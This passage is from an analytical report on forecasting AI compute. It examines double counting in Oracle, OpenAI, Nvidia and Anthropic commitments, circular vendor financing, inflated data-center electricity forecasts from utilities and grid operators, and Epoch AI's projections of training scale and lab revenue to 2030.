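The 50 cents is a rough estimate from Oracle's figures. In the quarter to August 2026, it spent $28.5 billion on capex and, according to Oracle (2026), delivered 850 megawatts of new capacity. That is $34 billion per gigawatt, about half of the $67 billion per gigawatt that OpenAI has promised to pay over five years. Some of the capex was for data centers that will open later, and Oracle leases some of what it uses, so the true share could be quite different. The 35 cents is based on the assumption that 70% of the capex goes to Nvidia.

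A forecaster who adds up all four rows gets 2.85 times the money that OpenAI plans to spend. If that ratio stays the same from year to year, the mistake is a level error. With the world's AI chip capacity growing 3.3-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the forecast would be about ten and a half months early. Using only one row avoids this error. The right row is OpenAI's commitment for estimating what customers must eventually pay, or Nvidia's sales for counting chips.

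Adding up the deals announced in September 2025 counts some of the same money more than once. OpenAI's $300 billion contract with Oracle, Oracle's $317 billion of new business and Nvidia's $100 billion investment in OpenAI total $717 billion. Only $317 billion of that was new sales, because Oracle's figure already includes most or all of OpenAI's contract, and Nvidia's investment is a way for OpenAI to pay its bills rather than an additional purchase.

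Double counting also distorts estimates of growth if a forecaster adds new entries to the total over time. Anthropic's commitments became public only in the autumn of 2026. A forecaster who had been tracking cloud companies' backlogs and then added them would see a jump in demand, even though the backlogs already included much of the money.

The overlap is hard to remove because the companies report the contracts in different places. capefearadvisors traces some of Anthropic's deals through its suppliers' filings. SpaceX reports a contract worth $1.25 billion a month, and the data-center company TeraWulf reports a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts. The debt on one set of chips leased to Anthropic is spread across four other companies' filings. But a deal with the cloud company CoreWeave, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, appears in a press release and not in any of CoreWeave's regulatory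 filings. A forecaster who relies on suppliers' filings would miss it, so the total can be too low as well as too high.

Nvidia is also an Oracle customer, which creates another loop. When Nvidia sells chips to Oracle and then rents computing power from it, the chips count toward Nvidia's sales and the rent counts toward Oracle's backlog.

### Turning a backlog into computing power

To turn a backlog into a compute forecast, a forecaster has to estimate when Oracle will deliver, how much a gigawatt costs, how many chips a gigawatt can run, and how likely the customers are to pay.

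A backlog can take much longer to turn into revenue than its size suggests. In March 2025, Oracle's chief executive, Safra Catz, expected the company's $130 billion backlog to increase revenue by about 15% in the next fiscal year. Between October 2025 and October 2026, Oracle kept its revenue target for fiscal 2030 at $225 billion or more, while its latest reported backlog rose by 46%. A forecaster who had raised expected revenue in proportion to the backlog would have predicted $328 billion for fiscal 2030. The new contracts may run beyond 2030, or Oracle may have already assumed those sales when it set the target.

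The price per gigawatt varies even more. OpenAI will pay Oracle $300 billion for 4.5 gigawatts over five years, or about $13 billion per gigawatt per year. inter.capital, an investment firm, describes a deal in which Anthropic promises Amazon more than $100 billion over ten years and secures up to 5 gigawatts, or about $2 billion per gigawatt per year. The two prices are not directly comparable, since Anthropic's sum is a minimum, the 5 gigawatts is a maximum that Amazon may take years to reach, and Amazon supplies chips of its own design. But a forecaster who applied Oracle's price to Anthropic's deal would predict about 0.75 gigawatts instead of up to 5.

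The number of chips per gigawatt is less uncertain. Nvidia's Jensen Huang equated 10 gigawatts with 4 million to 5 million GPUs (the type of chip that does most AI computing), according to Particle.news' *Nvidia Pledges Up to $100 Billion for OpenAI*. That is 400,000 to 500,000 per gigawatt. Oracle delivered more than 300,000 GPUs to its AI customers and added 850 megawatts over roughly the same period, which works out to about 350,000 GPUs per gigawatt. Newer chips tend to draw more power each, so the number per gigawatt can fall while computing power rises.

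Now take Oracle's whole backlog of $664 billion and suppose that all of it is for AI computing on OpenAI's terms:

- At $67 billion per gigawatt over five years, $664 billion pays for about 10 gigawatts.
- At 350,000 to 500,000 chips per gigawatt, that is 3.5 million to 5 million chips.
- If each chip does the work of four H100s (an assumed figure), Oracle would have 14 million to 20 million H100-equivalents.
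- At 850 megawatts a quarter, Oracle would need almost three years to deliver them.

Oracle's plans are similar. It expects to add 7 gigawatts over the next few years and to have more than 10 in total by May 2028. To add all 7 gigawatts by then, it must deliver about 1 gigawatt a quarter. It delivered 850 megawatts in the quarter to August, almost three times as much as in the quarter before. The match is partly coincidence, because the 10 gigawatts include about 3 that Oracle already has, some of which presumably serve ordinary cloud customers. Still, it suggests that the conversion gives a reasonable order of magnitude.

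If OpenAI could pay only half of the $300 billion, Oracle's backlog would shrink to $514 billion, and the same conversion would give 7.7 gigawatts, or 23% less. Other customers might buy some of the capacity OpenAI gave up. *Oracle's $300B OpenAI Deal and $523B RPO Expose Future AI Oversupply Risk*, an investment site's summary, reports that Oracle's managers say they can move capacity from one client to another within hours. If other customers replaced half of the lost sales, the estimate would be 8.8 gigawatts.

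The effect of an OpenAI default on computing power would depend on when it happened. If OpenAI ran short of money after Oracle had filled the data centers with chips, the computing power would still exist, and someone else would probably rent it at a lower price. If OpenAI ran short earlier, Oracle could cancel its orders, and the chips might never be made. The same investment site cites a Goldman Sachs warning that data-center occupancy will peak in late 2026. If that is right, Oracle would have a harder time finding replacement customers just as OpenAI's payments begin.

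Even a large shortfall would delay the world's total compute by a fairly short time. If every cloud company delivered 23% less than expected while capacity was growing 3.3-fold a year, the industry would reach a given level of capacity about two and a half months late. The delay would be much longer if the shortfall also slowed growth, and a default by OpenAI could well slow growth by scaring lenders away from other projects.

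### Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic's commitments are larger than OpenAI's contract with Oracle, and outsiders know more about their terms. In September 2026, Reuters saw a confidential version of its prospectus, in which Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six suppliers. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* carries the Reuters story, which gives these amounts:

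| Supplier | Amount | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (chip leases) | $161.2 billion | Neither side can cancel unless the other defaults |
| Google | At least $111.1 billion | Anthropic pays the difference if it uses less |
| Amazon | $110 billion | Similar to Google's terms |
| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion | Mostly cancelable with 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | Anthropic can cancel only if Microsoft seriously breaks the contract |
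| AMD | More than $20 billion | An expected amount |

The deals with Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft add up to $414 billion, or 80% of the total, which matches the share that Anthropic described as non-cancelable or payable regardless of use.

Estimates of Anthropic's commitments based on its public prospectus of October 26 differ. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a total of $542 billion to $567 billion, while Tully counted $630 billion from the same document. A week later, Anthropic's amended filing gave a total of $895.4 billion. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), $213.8 billion of this is subject to unmet conditions or unexpired termination rights, which leaves $682 billion, or 76%, in firmer commitments.

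The $518 billion figure covers Anthropic's commitments to six suppliers, while the $895 billion figure, from five weeks later, covers all of its purchase and lease obligations. A forecaster who put both in one series would find 73% growth, only some of which was real. For example, the ceiling on Anthropic's deals with Elon Musk's companies rose from $84.5 billion to $120.5 billion, and the minimum for Google rose by about $10 billion.

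Even the larger figure excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements that have no fixed price yet. But some of its suppliers still have to borrow money, find sites and get permits, so Anthropic may receive less computing power than it has ordered even if it can pay for all of it.

The payment dates matter more to a forecast than the total does. A further amendment on November 10 raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year from October 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, so only about half of the total can pay for computing power this decade.

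Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 annualizes to $67.8 billion, slightly less than the first year's payments. After that year, the payments average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. In the second quarter, Anthropic earned about two dollars for every dollar it spent on compute. To keep that ratio, it would need revenue of about $235 billion a year, 3.5 times its third-quarter pace. It would reach that level in less than a year if revenue grew fourfold annually, but growth of 30% a year would take almost five years, and by then most of these payments would be due. Anthropic could cover a gap with its cash, but the cash would not last long if growth fell to 30%.

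Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans for growth near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can still pay if sales disappoint. That is prudent if the percentile is right. But Anthropic signed many of these contracts after he said this, and its revenue forecasts have been badly wrong, though so far they have been too low.

### Whether circular financing inflates demand

Critics of these deals worry that AI companies are buying chips and computing power with their suppliers' money. Investors may take the resulting sales as a sign of demand and put in more money, which pays for more chips.

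This looks more serious when Nvidia's investment is compared with its own sales than with the price of Oracle's computing. Nvidia planned to invest up to $10 billion for each gigawatt. At Oracle's price, the full amount would pay for nine months of computing on that gigawatt, or 15% of a five-year contract. But Oracle receives most of that rent. On the assumptions in the table above, Nvidia would sell about $23 billion of equipment for each gigawatt, and the full investment would cover 43% of that. Nvidia's revenue would therefore make its business look stronger than it is.

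Anthropic's suppliers invest in it on a similar scale. In April 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion in Anthropic, which promised to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock and to supply more than $20 billion of computing capacity. In both cases, the supplier's new investment covers at most about a quarter of the purchases, and Anthropic has to fund the rest from other sources.

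Suppliers can also help a customer without buying its shares. Forkast describes $71 billion of debt in special-purpose companies that buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which helps design and supply those chips, guarantees about $30 billion of it. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom has to cover part of the lenders' losses. This worries me more than the share purchases, because lenders who rely on Broadcom's guarantee have less reason to check whether Anthropic can pay.

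Defenders reply that this is ordinary vendor finance. Makers of cars, aircraft and telephone equipment have long lent money to their customers, and most of those customers wanted the goods and paid for them. Nvidia's sales are also large compared with its first $10 billion for OpenAI. Huang's figures imply at least $175 billion in Hopper and Blackwell sales through October 2025, assuming a Blackwell chip cost at least as much as a Hopper. The first $10 billion is about 6% of $175 billion. The full $100 billion would be 57%, but Nvidia would pay it over several years in which it expects to sell far more.

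The terms of Nvidia's plan also limit how much demand it could create. After the first payment, Nvidia would pay only as OpenAI deployed each gigawatt, so someone else would have to finance the construction. Nvidia would also get OpenAI shares in return for its money. If OpenAI buys $23 billion of equipment and Nvidia pays $10 billion for shares worth that much, Nvidia has made a genuine $23 billion sale and a separate investment. If the shares prove worthless, it has in effect sold the equipment for $13 billion. How much Nvidia's sales were inflated therefore depends on OpenAI's value, which nobody will know for years.

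A better test is whether customers outside the circle pay enough to cover AI companies' computing costs. Anthropic passed this test in the second quarter of 2026, when its revenue was twice its computing costs. Some of that revenue came from inside the circle, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft are both customers of Anthropic and investors in it. But Anthropic would have failed the test only if they had supplied more than half of its revenue.

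OpenAI is in a weaker position because its annual payments to Oracle will average more than its current revenue run rate. Unless its sales grow, it will need money from investors, some of whom may be its suppliers. The claim that circular financing inflates demand is therefore much stronger for the computing power OpenAI has promised to buy from 2027 than for what Anthropic already uses, where it is fairly weak.

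### Chips that work whoever paid for them

If Nvidia's investment lets OpenAI install a gigawatt of computing capacity in 2027 that it could not otherwise have afforded until 2029, OpenAI can train larger models two years sooner. A forecaster who dismissed that gigawatt as fake demand would underestimate near-term compute.

Later growth becomes less certain because the companies' finances are linked. If OpenAI ran out of money, Oracle would lose up to 45% of its backlog and still owe rent on its data centers. Nvidia would lose a customer and the value of its shares in that customer, just when other buyers needed its help. If each company has an 80% chance of keeping its promises, and those chances are independent, the chance that all three break their promises is less than 1%. If Oracle and Nvidia break theirs whenever OpenAI does, it is 20%. A forecaster who treats the three promises as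 separate evidence will badly underestimate the risk that growth suddenly stops.

Supplier finance can also distort the measured growth rate, even if nobody defaults. Suppose AI companies can afford 1 gigawatt of new capacity in the first year, 2 in the second and 4 in the third, and suppliers finance 1 extra gigawatt in the second year only. Purchases are then 1, 3 and 4 gigawatts. After the second year, a forecaster who extrapolated the threefold growth would predict 9 gigawatts for the third, more than twice the actual 4. The financing would have raised total capacity over the three years only from 7 gigawatts to 8. If it were a loan, the AI companies would also have to repay it, which would leave less money for chips in the fourth year.

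## Forecasts of data-center electricity demand

OpenAI's contract with Oracle calls for 4.5 gigawatts (GW) of electricity, and each gigawatt can run 350,000 to 500,000 AI chips. Utilities must plan years ahead to supply that much power, and they base their forecasts of data-center demand on developers' requests. Developers request much more power than they will ever use, which makes these forecasts less reliable evidence about future compute.

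### From request to forecast

A developer who wants to build a data center asks the local utility for a connection. The utility works out what new equipment the site needs, then gives the developer a cost and a date. The developer decides whether to sign a contract only after receiving these, according to London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025), a study for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental group.

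Power plants and power lines often take longer to build than data centers do, so utilities cannot wait for signed contracts before planning for new demand. Their forecasts also include early requests, but increasingly count only part of the power requested. For example, if a planner gives a hypothetical 500-megawatt project with a signed contract a 90% chance of going ahead, and one of the same size without a contract a 20% chance, the two add 550 megawatts to the forecast. These percentages are partly guesswork, because utilities have little experience of how many large data-center projects are canceled.

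Grid operators, which run the network across a region, then combine the utilities' figures. PJM, the largest in the US, has no queue of its own and relies on what utilities submit, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026). ERCOT, which runs the main Texas grid, does track requests from large customers. ERCOT (2026) gives these totals for April:

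| Stage | GW |
|---|---|
| No studies submitted yet | 321 |
| Under ERCOT's review | 93.7 |
| Met ERCOT's planning requirements | 22 |
| Approved to connect, not yet operating | 3.2 |
| Drawing power | 5.9 |
| Total | 445.8 |

*Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* (Walton, 2026) reports that data centers make up almost 90% of the state's large-load interconnection queue. Only 1.3% of the capacity in the queue was drawing power, and ERCOT, the grid operator, had not received any studies for 72% of it. By August the queue had reached an estimated 474 GW, five and a half times the most power Texas has ever used at once.

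### How one data center becomes several

Requesting power costs developers very little. A former Texas utility commissioner quoted by London Economics International points out that developers will keep buying places in the queue as long as a place costs less than the chance of using it is worth. Several developers may also be competing for the same tenant. Meta's former energy strategy director said that technology companies receive the same project in several bids.

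Suppose an AI company wants a single 1 GW data center. Three developers compete to build it, and each applies to two different utilities, so six utilities have a total of 6 GW of requests. If each utility gives its request a 50% chance, their forecasts add up to 3 GW. The right chance is one in six, but no utility could know that without seeing the other five requests.

Big announced contracts probably make this worse. McKinsey's *Powering AI* describes early-stage developers who try to secure grid connection rights and then sell the project to a company that can fund construction. Developers who read about Oracle's contract with OpenAI had a reason to claim a site, whether or not Oracle had shown any interest in it. A forecaster who counts both the contract and the requests it attracted is again counting the same demand twice.

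Utilities have only a weak incentive to question high demand forecasts, because regulators generally let them charge customers for what they build, plus a return.

### How large the overstatement is

Industry estimates of the excess in connection requests are large but imprecise. A former Google engineering director said that developers request five to ten grid connections for every data center they build. McKinsey finds that requests total nine times the new demand it expects by 2030 in one scenario. Even the projects that developers have contracted or are very likely to start within a year total about twice that demand.

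The utilities' discounted forecasts are much closer to reality than the raw queues. In *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running*, a report from the consultancy Grid Strategies, Wilson, Meyer and colleagues (2025) added up forecasts from across the US. Utilities expected peak demand to grow by 166 GW in five years, with data centers accounting for about 90 GW. The investment bank TD Cowen projected only 65 GW of data-center growth, based on expected chip shipments, and the tracking service Cleanview listed about 60 GW of data centers due to open by 2029. Wilson and colleagues conclude that utilities still overstated data-center growth by roughly 25 GW, or about 40%.

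That estimate is also uncertain. TD Cowen made its projection in May 2024, almost eighteen months before the comparison, and Cleanview may not track every project. If chip shipments have exceeded TD Cowen's expectations, the utilities' forecasts were less wrong than they seem.

Slow growth in electricity use is another reason for doubt. Utilities expected it to average 5.7% a year through 2030, but the US Energy Information Administration expects only 2% in both 2026 and 2027, according to *Solar generation expected to grow 21% this year, 18% in 2027* (Walton, 2026). To reach the level utilities forecast for 2030, electricity use would then have to grow more than 8% a year for three years, close to the pace of the 1950s.

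### Checking the gigawatts against the chips

A data center without chips uses hardly any power, so the world's chip output limits how much new demand is possible. London Economics International used this to test the utilities' forecasts. It added up forecasts for regions with 77% of US generating capacity, taking the low case where there was a range, and found 57 GW of data-center growth from 2025 through 2030. Nvidia, AMD and Intel had shipped 3.85 million data-center chips in 2023. London Economics International assumed that output would grow 19% in 2024 and more slowly after that, which implies about 38.7 million chips over the six years. It put the power for each chip, including cooling and other equipment, at about 1.5 kilowatts in 2025, rising to 1.75 by 2030. At an average of 1.63 kilowatts:

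38.7 million chips × 1.63 kilowatts = 63 GW.

The US would therefore need 90% of the world's new chips, but it has less than half of the world's data-center capacity. With half of those chips, it could add only about 32 GW.

The method is good, but the inputs are out of date. Nvidia's estimate works out to 2 to 2.5 kilowatts per chip, and Oracle's recent deliveries suggest about 2.8. London Economics International also left out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves and took its growth rates from the semiconductor industry as a whole. The next table repeats the calculation with other values. The last two columns give the share of the world's new chips that the US would need to reach the 57 GW forecast and the utilities' later forecast of 90 GW.

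| Growth in chip output after 2024 | Power per chip | Chips made, 2025–30 | Power they could use | Share for 57 GW | Share for 90 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% a year (the study's average) | 1.63 kW | 39 million | 63 GW | 90% | 143% |
| 9% a year | 2.5 kW | 39 million | 97 GW | 59% | 93% |
| 25% a year | 2.5 kW | 64 million | 161 GW | 35% | 56% |
| 50% a year | 2.5 kW | 143 million | 357 GW | 16% | 25% |

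If the US gets half of the chips, 15% annual growth in chip output is enough to reach the 57 GW forecast, and about 28% is enough to reach 90 GW. Recent growth has been much faster than either. Even if each year's chips had twice the computing power of the previous year's, the number sold would have to rise about 65% a year to match the 3.3-fold annual growth in computing capacity that Epoch AI estimates.

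One of the study's errors instead raises every row of the table. The starting figure probably includes many small chips that use far less than 2.5 kilowatts, because Nvidia had sold only about 7 million of its large Hopper and Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. But if output keeps growing at 50% or more, only a very large correction would make chips the limit. The check therefore gives little reason to reject a forecast of 57 or even 90 GW, though money, construction or the power supply could still hold growth below that.

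### What planners changed

Utilities have tried to make speculative requests for power more expensive. Some now charge customers for at least 50 to 85% of their contracted capacity, whether or not they use it. These charges apply for at least one year, and some proposals would apply them for 30. Portland General Electric, a utility in Oregon, proposed an upfront deposit to reserve capacity. These terms help only once a developer signs a contract, so they do little about the early requests that still count toward forecasts.

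To tighten its count of projects, PJM now requires utilities to report each project's contract status and to ask customers whether they have made duplicate requests elsewhere. For projects due in the next few years, PJM looks for firm commitments, such as a service contract, and it treats later projects as less certain. It has also hired a consultancy to study data-center demand independently.

Forecasts have since fallen in several places. PJM lowered its outlook in January 2026 because some projects had no firm commitment to take power or to build, according to Energy Connects' *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom*. Howland's *Exelon ‘high probability’ data center load falls 40%* (2026) reports that the utility Exelon cut its "high probability" data-center load by 40%, to 11 GW, after it began using service agreements to screen out speculative projects. Georgia Power's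 expected large-customer demand had already dropped by 6 GW in one quarter of 2025 as projects left its pipeline, according to E3 (2025).

A modest cut to a forecast can greatly reduce the new supply planners think they need. PJM had planned an emergency purchase of 6.8 GW of generating capacity. After utilities lowered their forecasts, Jefferies analysts thought the purchase could shrink to 0.63 GW, according to *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). That would be a 91% reduction, but the 6 GW difference is less than 4% of PJM's record peak demand.

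Texas made the largest revision. In April 2026, ERCOT (2026) projected demand of 368 GW by 2032, more than four times its record of 85.5 GW. Regulators considered the number almost certainly flawed, according to the Texas Tribune, and ERCOT stopped issuing official forecasts while it reworked its method. ERCOT had proposed two corrections. One was to calculate what share of the computing sites due to connect by March 2026 had done so, and apply that share to later projects. The other was to base its count of large customers only on "Batch Zero", the first group to go through a new connection process.

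By late July, ERCOT's chief executive was telling lawmakers that demand could reach 175 GW by 2032 (Webb, 2026, *Texas power demand could double with data center surge*). This lowered the expected growth above the state's record demand by 68%, but 175 GW would still be double that record.

When a forecast falls, some of the projects removed from it may have been real plans that developers gave up because of local opposition or a long wait for power.

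### Real shortages and missing demand

Power is scarce in some places even without the speculative projects. During a heat wave in July 2026, PJM expected demand to approach or break its 2006 record of 165.6 GW. DiGangi (2026) reports in *PJM anticipates new peak demand record as heat wave tests power grid* that PJM obtained permission to cut off data centers and other large customers as a last resort. But the record had stood for twenty years, which shows how little total demand had grown before then.

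*PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that a study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator found PJM could have power shortages on more than 13 days a year in the worst case, over 100 times its planning standard. This is a good reason to build power plants if data-center demand grows as the researchers assumed, but it is weak evidence that demand will grow that much, because they put that growth into their model.

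Utilities have also had to raise their five-year growth forecast repeatedly, from 24 GW in 2022 to 38, then 64, then 166 GW in 2025. The last jump probably includes many projects counted more than once, but the early forecasts look far too low. In late 2025, developers planned to open sixteen data centers of at least a gigawatt each in 2026 and 2027, and had begun building about half of them. The sixteen would together demand nearly 30 GW, more than the growth utilities had expected in 2022 from all customers over five years.

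Some data centers may barely appear in utility forecasts because they generate their own electricity. Wilson and colleagues cite an estimate that such sites make up 9% of planned US data centers but a third of the planned capacity. A forecaster who measures AI growth by demand on the grid could miss much of that capacity.

### Which errors reach a compute forecast

Phantom data centers inflate a forecast when the forecaster treats planned gigawatts as future computing capacity. If utilities expect 90 GW of growth over five years and only 65 GW arrives, the forecast will include about 10 million chips that are never installed. If the growth comes at a steady pace, the forecaster will also expect the first 65 GW about 17 months too early. Estimates that start from chip sales are not affected, because nobody buys a second set of chips for a duplicate request.

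Using a raw queue would be far worse. The data centers in the Texas queue alone would need about 170 million chips.

Speculative requests can also reduce the compute that companies build by delaying serious projects. In August 2026, the governor of Texas ordered an audit of every data center in the queue, and ERCOT postponed its Batch Zero review (Walton 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). CenterPoint, a Texas utility, had expected about 14 GW of its requests to qualify for that review (Walton 2026, *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas’ ‘Batch Zero’ large-load interconnection*). A long delay to the review would affect compute even if every chip were ready. Overbuilding power plants would have the opposite effect, because the spare capacity would make it easier to open data centers later.

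Most of the cost of a wrong forecast stays in the power system. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants in advance to be available, and higher expected demand raises the price. Data centers accounted for nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from its last four auctions (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). In November 2026, PJM's market monitor and consumer advocates asked it to delay the next auction until it removed data centers from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). Customers can lose money even when a data center opens, because the data center may last about 15 years, while they pay for a new gas plant over 30 or 40.

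## Epoch AI's projections of scaling to 2030

Besides its databases of AI chips and company finances, Epoch AI has made two long projections of AI development to 2030. In 2024, it worked out how large a training run the world's power plants and chip factories could support. In 2025, it considered whether anyone would pay for such a run, relying partly on AI companies' revenue.

### What power and chips would allow

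The compute used to train leading models was growing about 4x a year in 2024. Epoch AI found that this growth could probably continue until 2030, when a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP (arithmetic operations) would be feasible. That is 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, which took around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and about the same jump as from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

The projection compares four possible limits:

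| Limit | Available by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips for training | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (pieces of text or other data) | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays within and between chips | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

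Epoch AI expected power to run short first. It started from Meta's model Llama 3.1 405B, which trained on 16,000 chips drawing 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much computation, but chips would be 4 times as efficient, simpler arithmetic would halve the remaining energy use, and training would last 3 times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or about 6 gigawatts.

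To see whether one company could get that much, Epoch AI assumed that US data-center capacity would grow from 40 GW to 90 GW. Other uses would take 60 GW, which leaves 30 GW for AI. The best-supplied company might have a third of that and use 80% of its share, about 8 GW, for one run.

Epoch AI used utilities' demand forecasts to choose its growth rate. If those forecasts overstated the 50 GW of growth by 40%, as Wilson and colleagues think utilities' forecasts did in 2025, capacity would reach only 76 GW, and AI would get 16 GW instead of 30. That would nearly halve the largest possible training run, which amounts to a delay of about six months if training compute grows 4x a year.

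So far the estimate looks too low. OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Even if OpenAI reaches that level two years late, it will have more power than any company could use for a single training run in 2030 under the 2024 projection.

In its 2024 projection, Epoch AI noted that scaling would require developers to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, but it left a full analysis of whether they would do so outside its scope.

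### Revenue as a test of funding

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, fills part of this gap. It projects that the largest training run in 2030 will use about 10²⁹ FLOP, half the amount projected in 2024, on a cluster of chips that costs about $200 billion. The leading developers' revenue had been growing 2–3x a year, and at 3x it would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. Developers could therefore have evidence that each investment had paid off before making the next.

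OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of $6.5 billion at the start of 2025. That would grow to $1.6 trillion by the start of 2030 if it tripled every year, or $208 billion if it only doubled. The claim holds at both growth rates, though only just at the lower one.

Whether such revenue is enough depends on which cost it has to cover. A cluster's purchase price is what someone pays for the hardware before any training begins. A model's amortized cost is the part of that price its training uses up. Suppose the $200 billion cluster lasts four years and a developer trains one model on all of it for two months. The training uses one twenty-fourth of the cluster's life, so the model's amortized cost is about $8.3 billion. The developer can use the other 46 months for experiments, training later models and serving paying customers.

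The purchase price of the largest clusters has risen 1.9x a year, while the amortized cost of leading models has risen 2.5x, partly because training runs have become longer. If the largest runs cost $500 million at the start of 2026, as Bengio and colleagues estimate, growth of 2.5x a year would bring that to about $20 billion in 2030.

A developer that rents its chips never has to find the purchase price, but it does have to pay rent on the whole cluster, including the months when it is not training its best model. A better test of revenue is therefore whether it covers the rent:

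- *AI in 2030* expects the largest run to need about 10 GW. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the upfront cost of a 1 GW data center at $38 billion, so the full price would be about $380 billion, including the buildings and power equipment.
- Oracle's contract with OpenAI works out to about $13 billion per gigawatt per year. At that price, 10 GW would rent for $130 billion a year.
- Epoch AI expects developers to use similar amounts of compute for training and for serving customers, which doubles the bill to $260 billion.
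- Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. A developer with the same ratio would need revenue of about $470 billion a year.

Anthropic's run rate in October 2026 was $81 billion. Revenue would have to rise almost sixfold to pass this test, but Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025.

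*AI in 2030* also uses share prices as evidence. To justify its share price at the time, Nvidia would have needed annual revenue of about $200 billion, which suggested that investors expected even more spending on AI services. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because investors partly base their expectations on the same revenue trend. Their expectations were still plausible, since Nvidia's data-center sales in the nine months to October 2025 came to $131 billion, or $175 billion annualized.

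### OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue

Since the 2025 projection, revenue has grown much faster than 3x a year. You and Bye add the two companies' run rates to avoid mistaking a change in market share for growth. Their combined run rate was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August 2026. It grew 3.1x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annualized rate of 7.5x so far in 2026.

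They offer two readings: either coding agents caused a one-off burst of growth, or AI may not mature as earlier technologies did, because it is on the way to automating the whole economy. Which is right depends partly on whether revenue comes from better models or from more people adopting the existing ones. Adoption slows within a few years, but each improvement in models may start a new round.

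The series adds Anthropic's gross revenue to OpenAI's net revenue. You and Bye mention the difference in a note but don't correct for it. Putting both companies on a net basis requires estimating how much Anthropic's partners keep. Sales through Amazon and Google rose from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, according to 龙 in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese summary of a Reuters report on the confidential prospectus. Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar of these sales in 2025, a total of $351 million, or 7.6% of Anthropic's revenue.

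In the first half of 2026, partner fees were about 17% of total revenue. If partners still took 16 cents per dollar of sales, their fees could not exceed 16% of revenue even if every sale went through a partner, so they must now take a larger cut. A likely reason is that their cut depends on Anthropic's gross margin, which rises as the cost of serving a customer falls relative to the price. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) cites a report that Anthropic gives cloud partners about half of its gross margin on sales made through them.

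Putting both companies on a gross basis requires an estimate of OpenAI's sales through Microsoft's cloud, Azure. OpenAI counted only its 20% cut of these sales, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates in *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle* that OpenAI's $25 billion run rate in February 2026 would have been about $35 billion if those sales were counted in full. The ratio between these figures is 1.4, the same as between the $50 billion and $70 billion figures in the autumn.

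The next table gives the combined run rate in billions of dollars, assuming that OpenAI's ratio was 1.4 throughout, that Anthropic made up $0.1 billion of the first total, and that partners kept 5%, 7.6% and 17% of Anthropic's revenue at the last three dates.

| | Start of 2024 | Start of 2025 | Start of 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 2.1 | 6.5 | 30 | 105 |
| Both net | 2.1 | 6.4 | 29 | 94 |
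| Both gross | 2.9 | 8.7 | 38 | 121 |

The published total for August is 12% above the net total and 13% below the gross total. Growth in 2024 and 2025 is almost the same on either basis as in the published series. Growth in 2026 is lower on both, because the published series uses a more generous measure of revenue for Anthropic than for OpenAI, and Anthropic's share of the total has been rising. The next table shows how long combined revenue would take from August 2026 to reach $1 trillion a year.

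| | Growth in 2026, per year | Months to $1 trillion at that rate | At 3x a year | At 2x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 7.5x | 13 | 25 | 39 |
| Both net | 6.5x | 15 | 26 | 41 |
| Both gross | 6.3x | 14 | 23 | 37 |

Changing the accounting basis moves the date by at most four months, while changing the growth rate from 7.5x to 2x moves it by about two years. Growth also accelerates in 2026 on every basis, so the accounting difference can't show which of You and Bye's readings is right.

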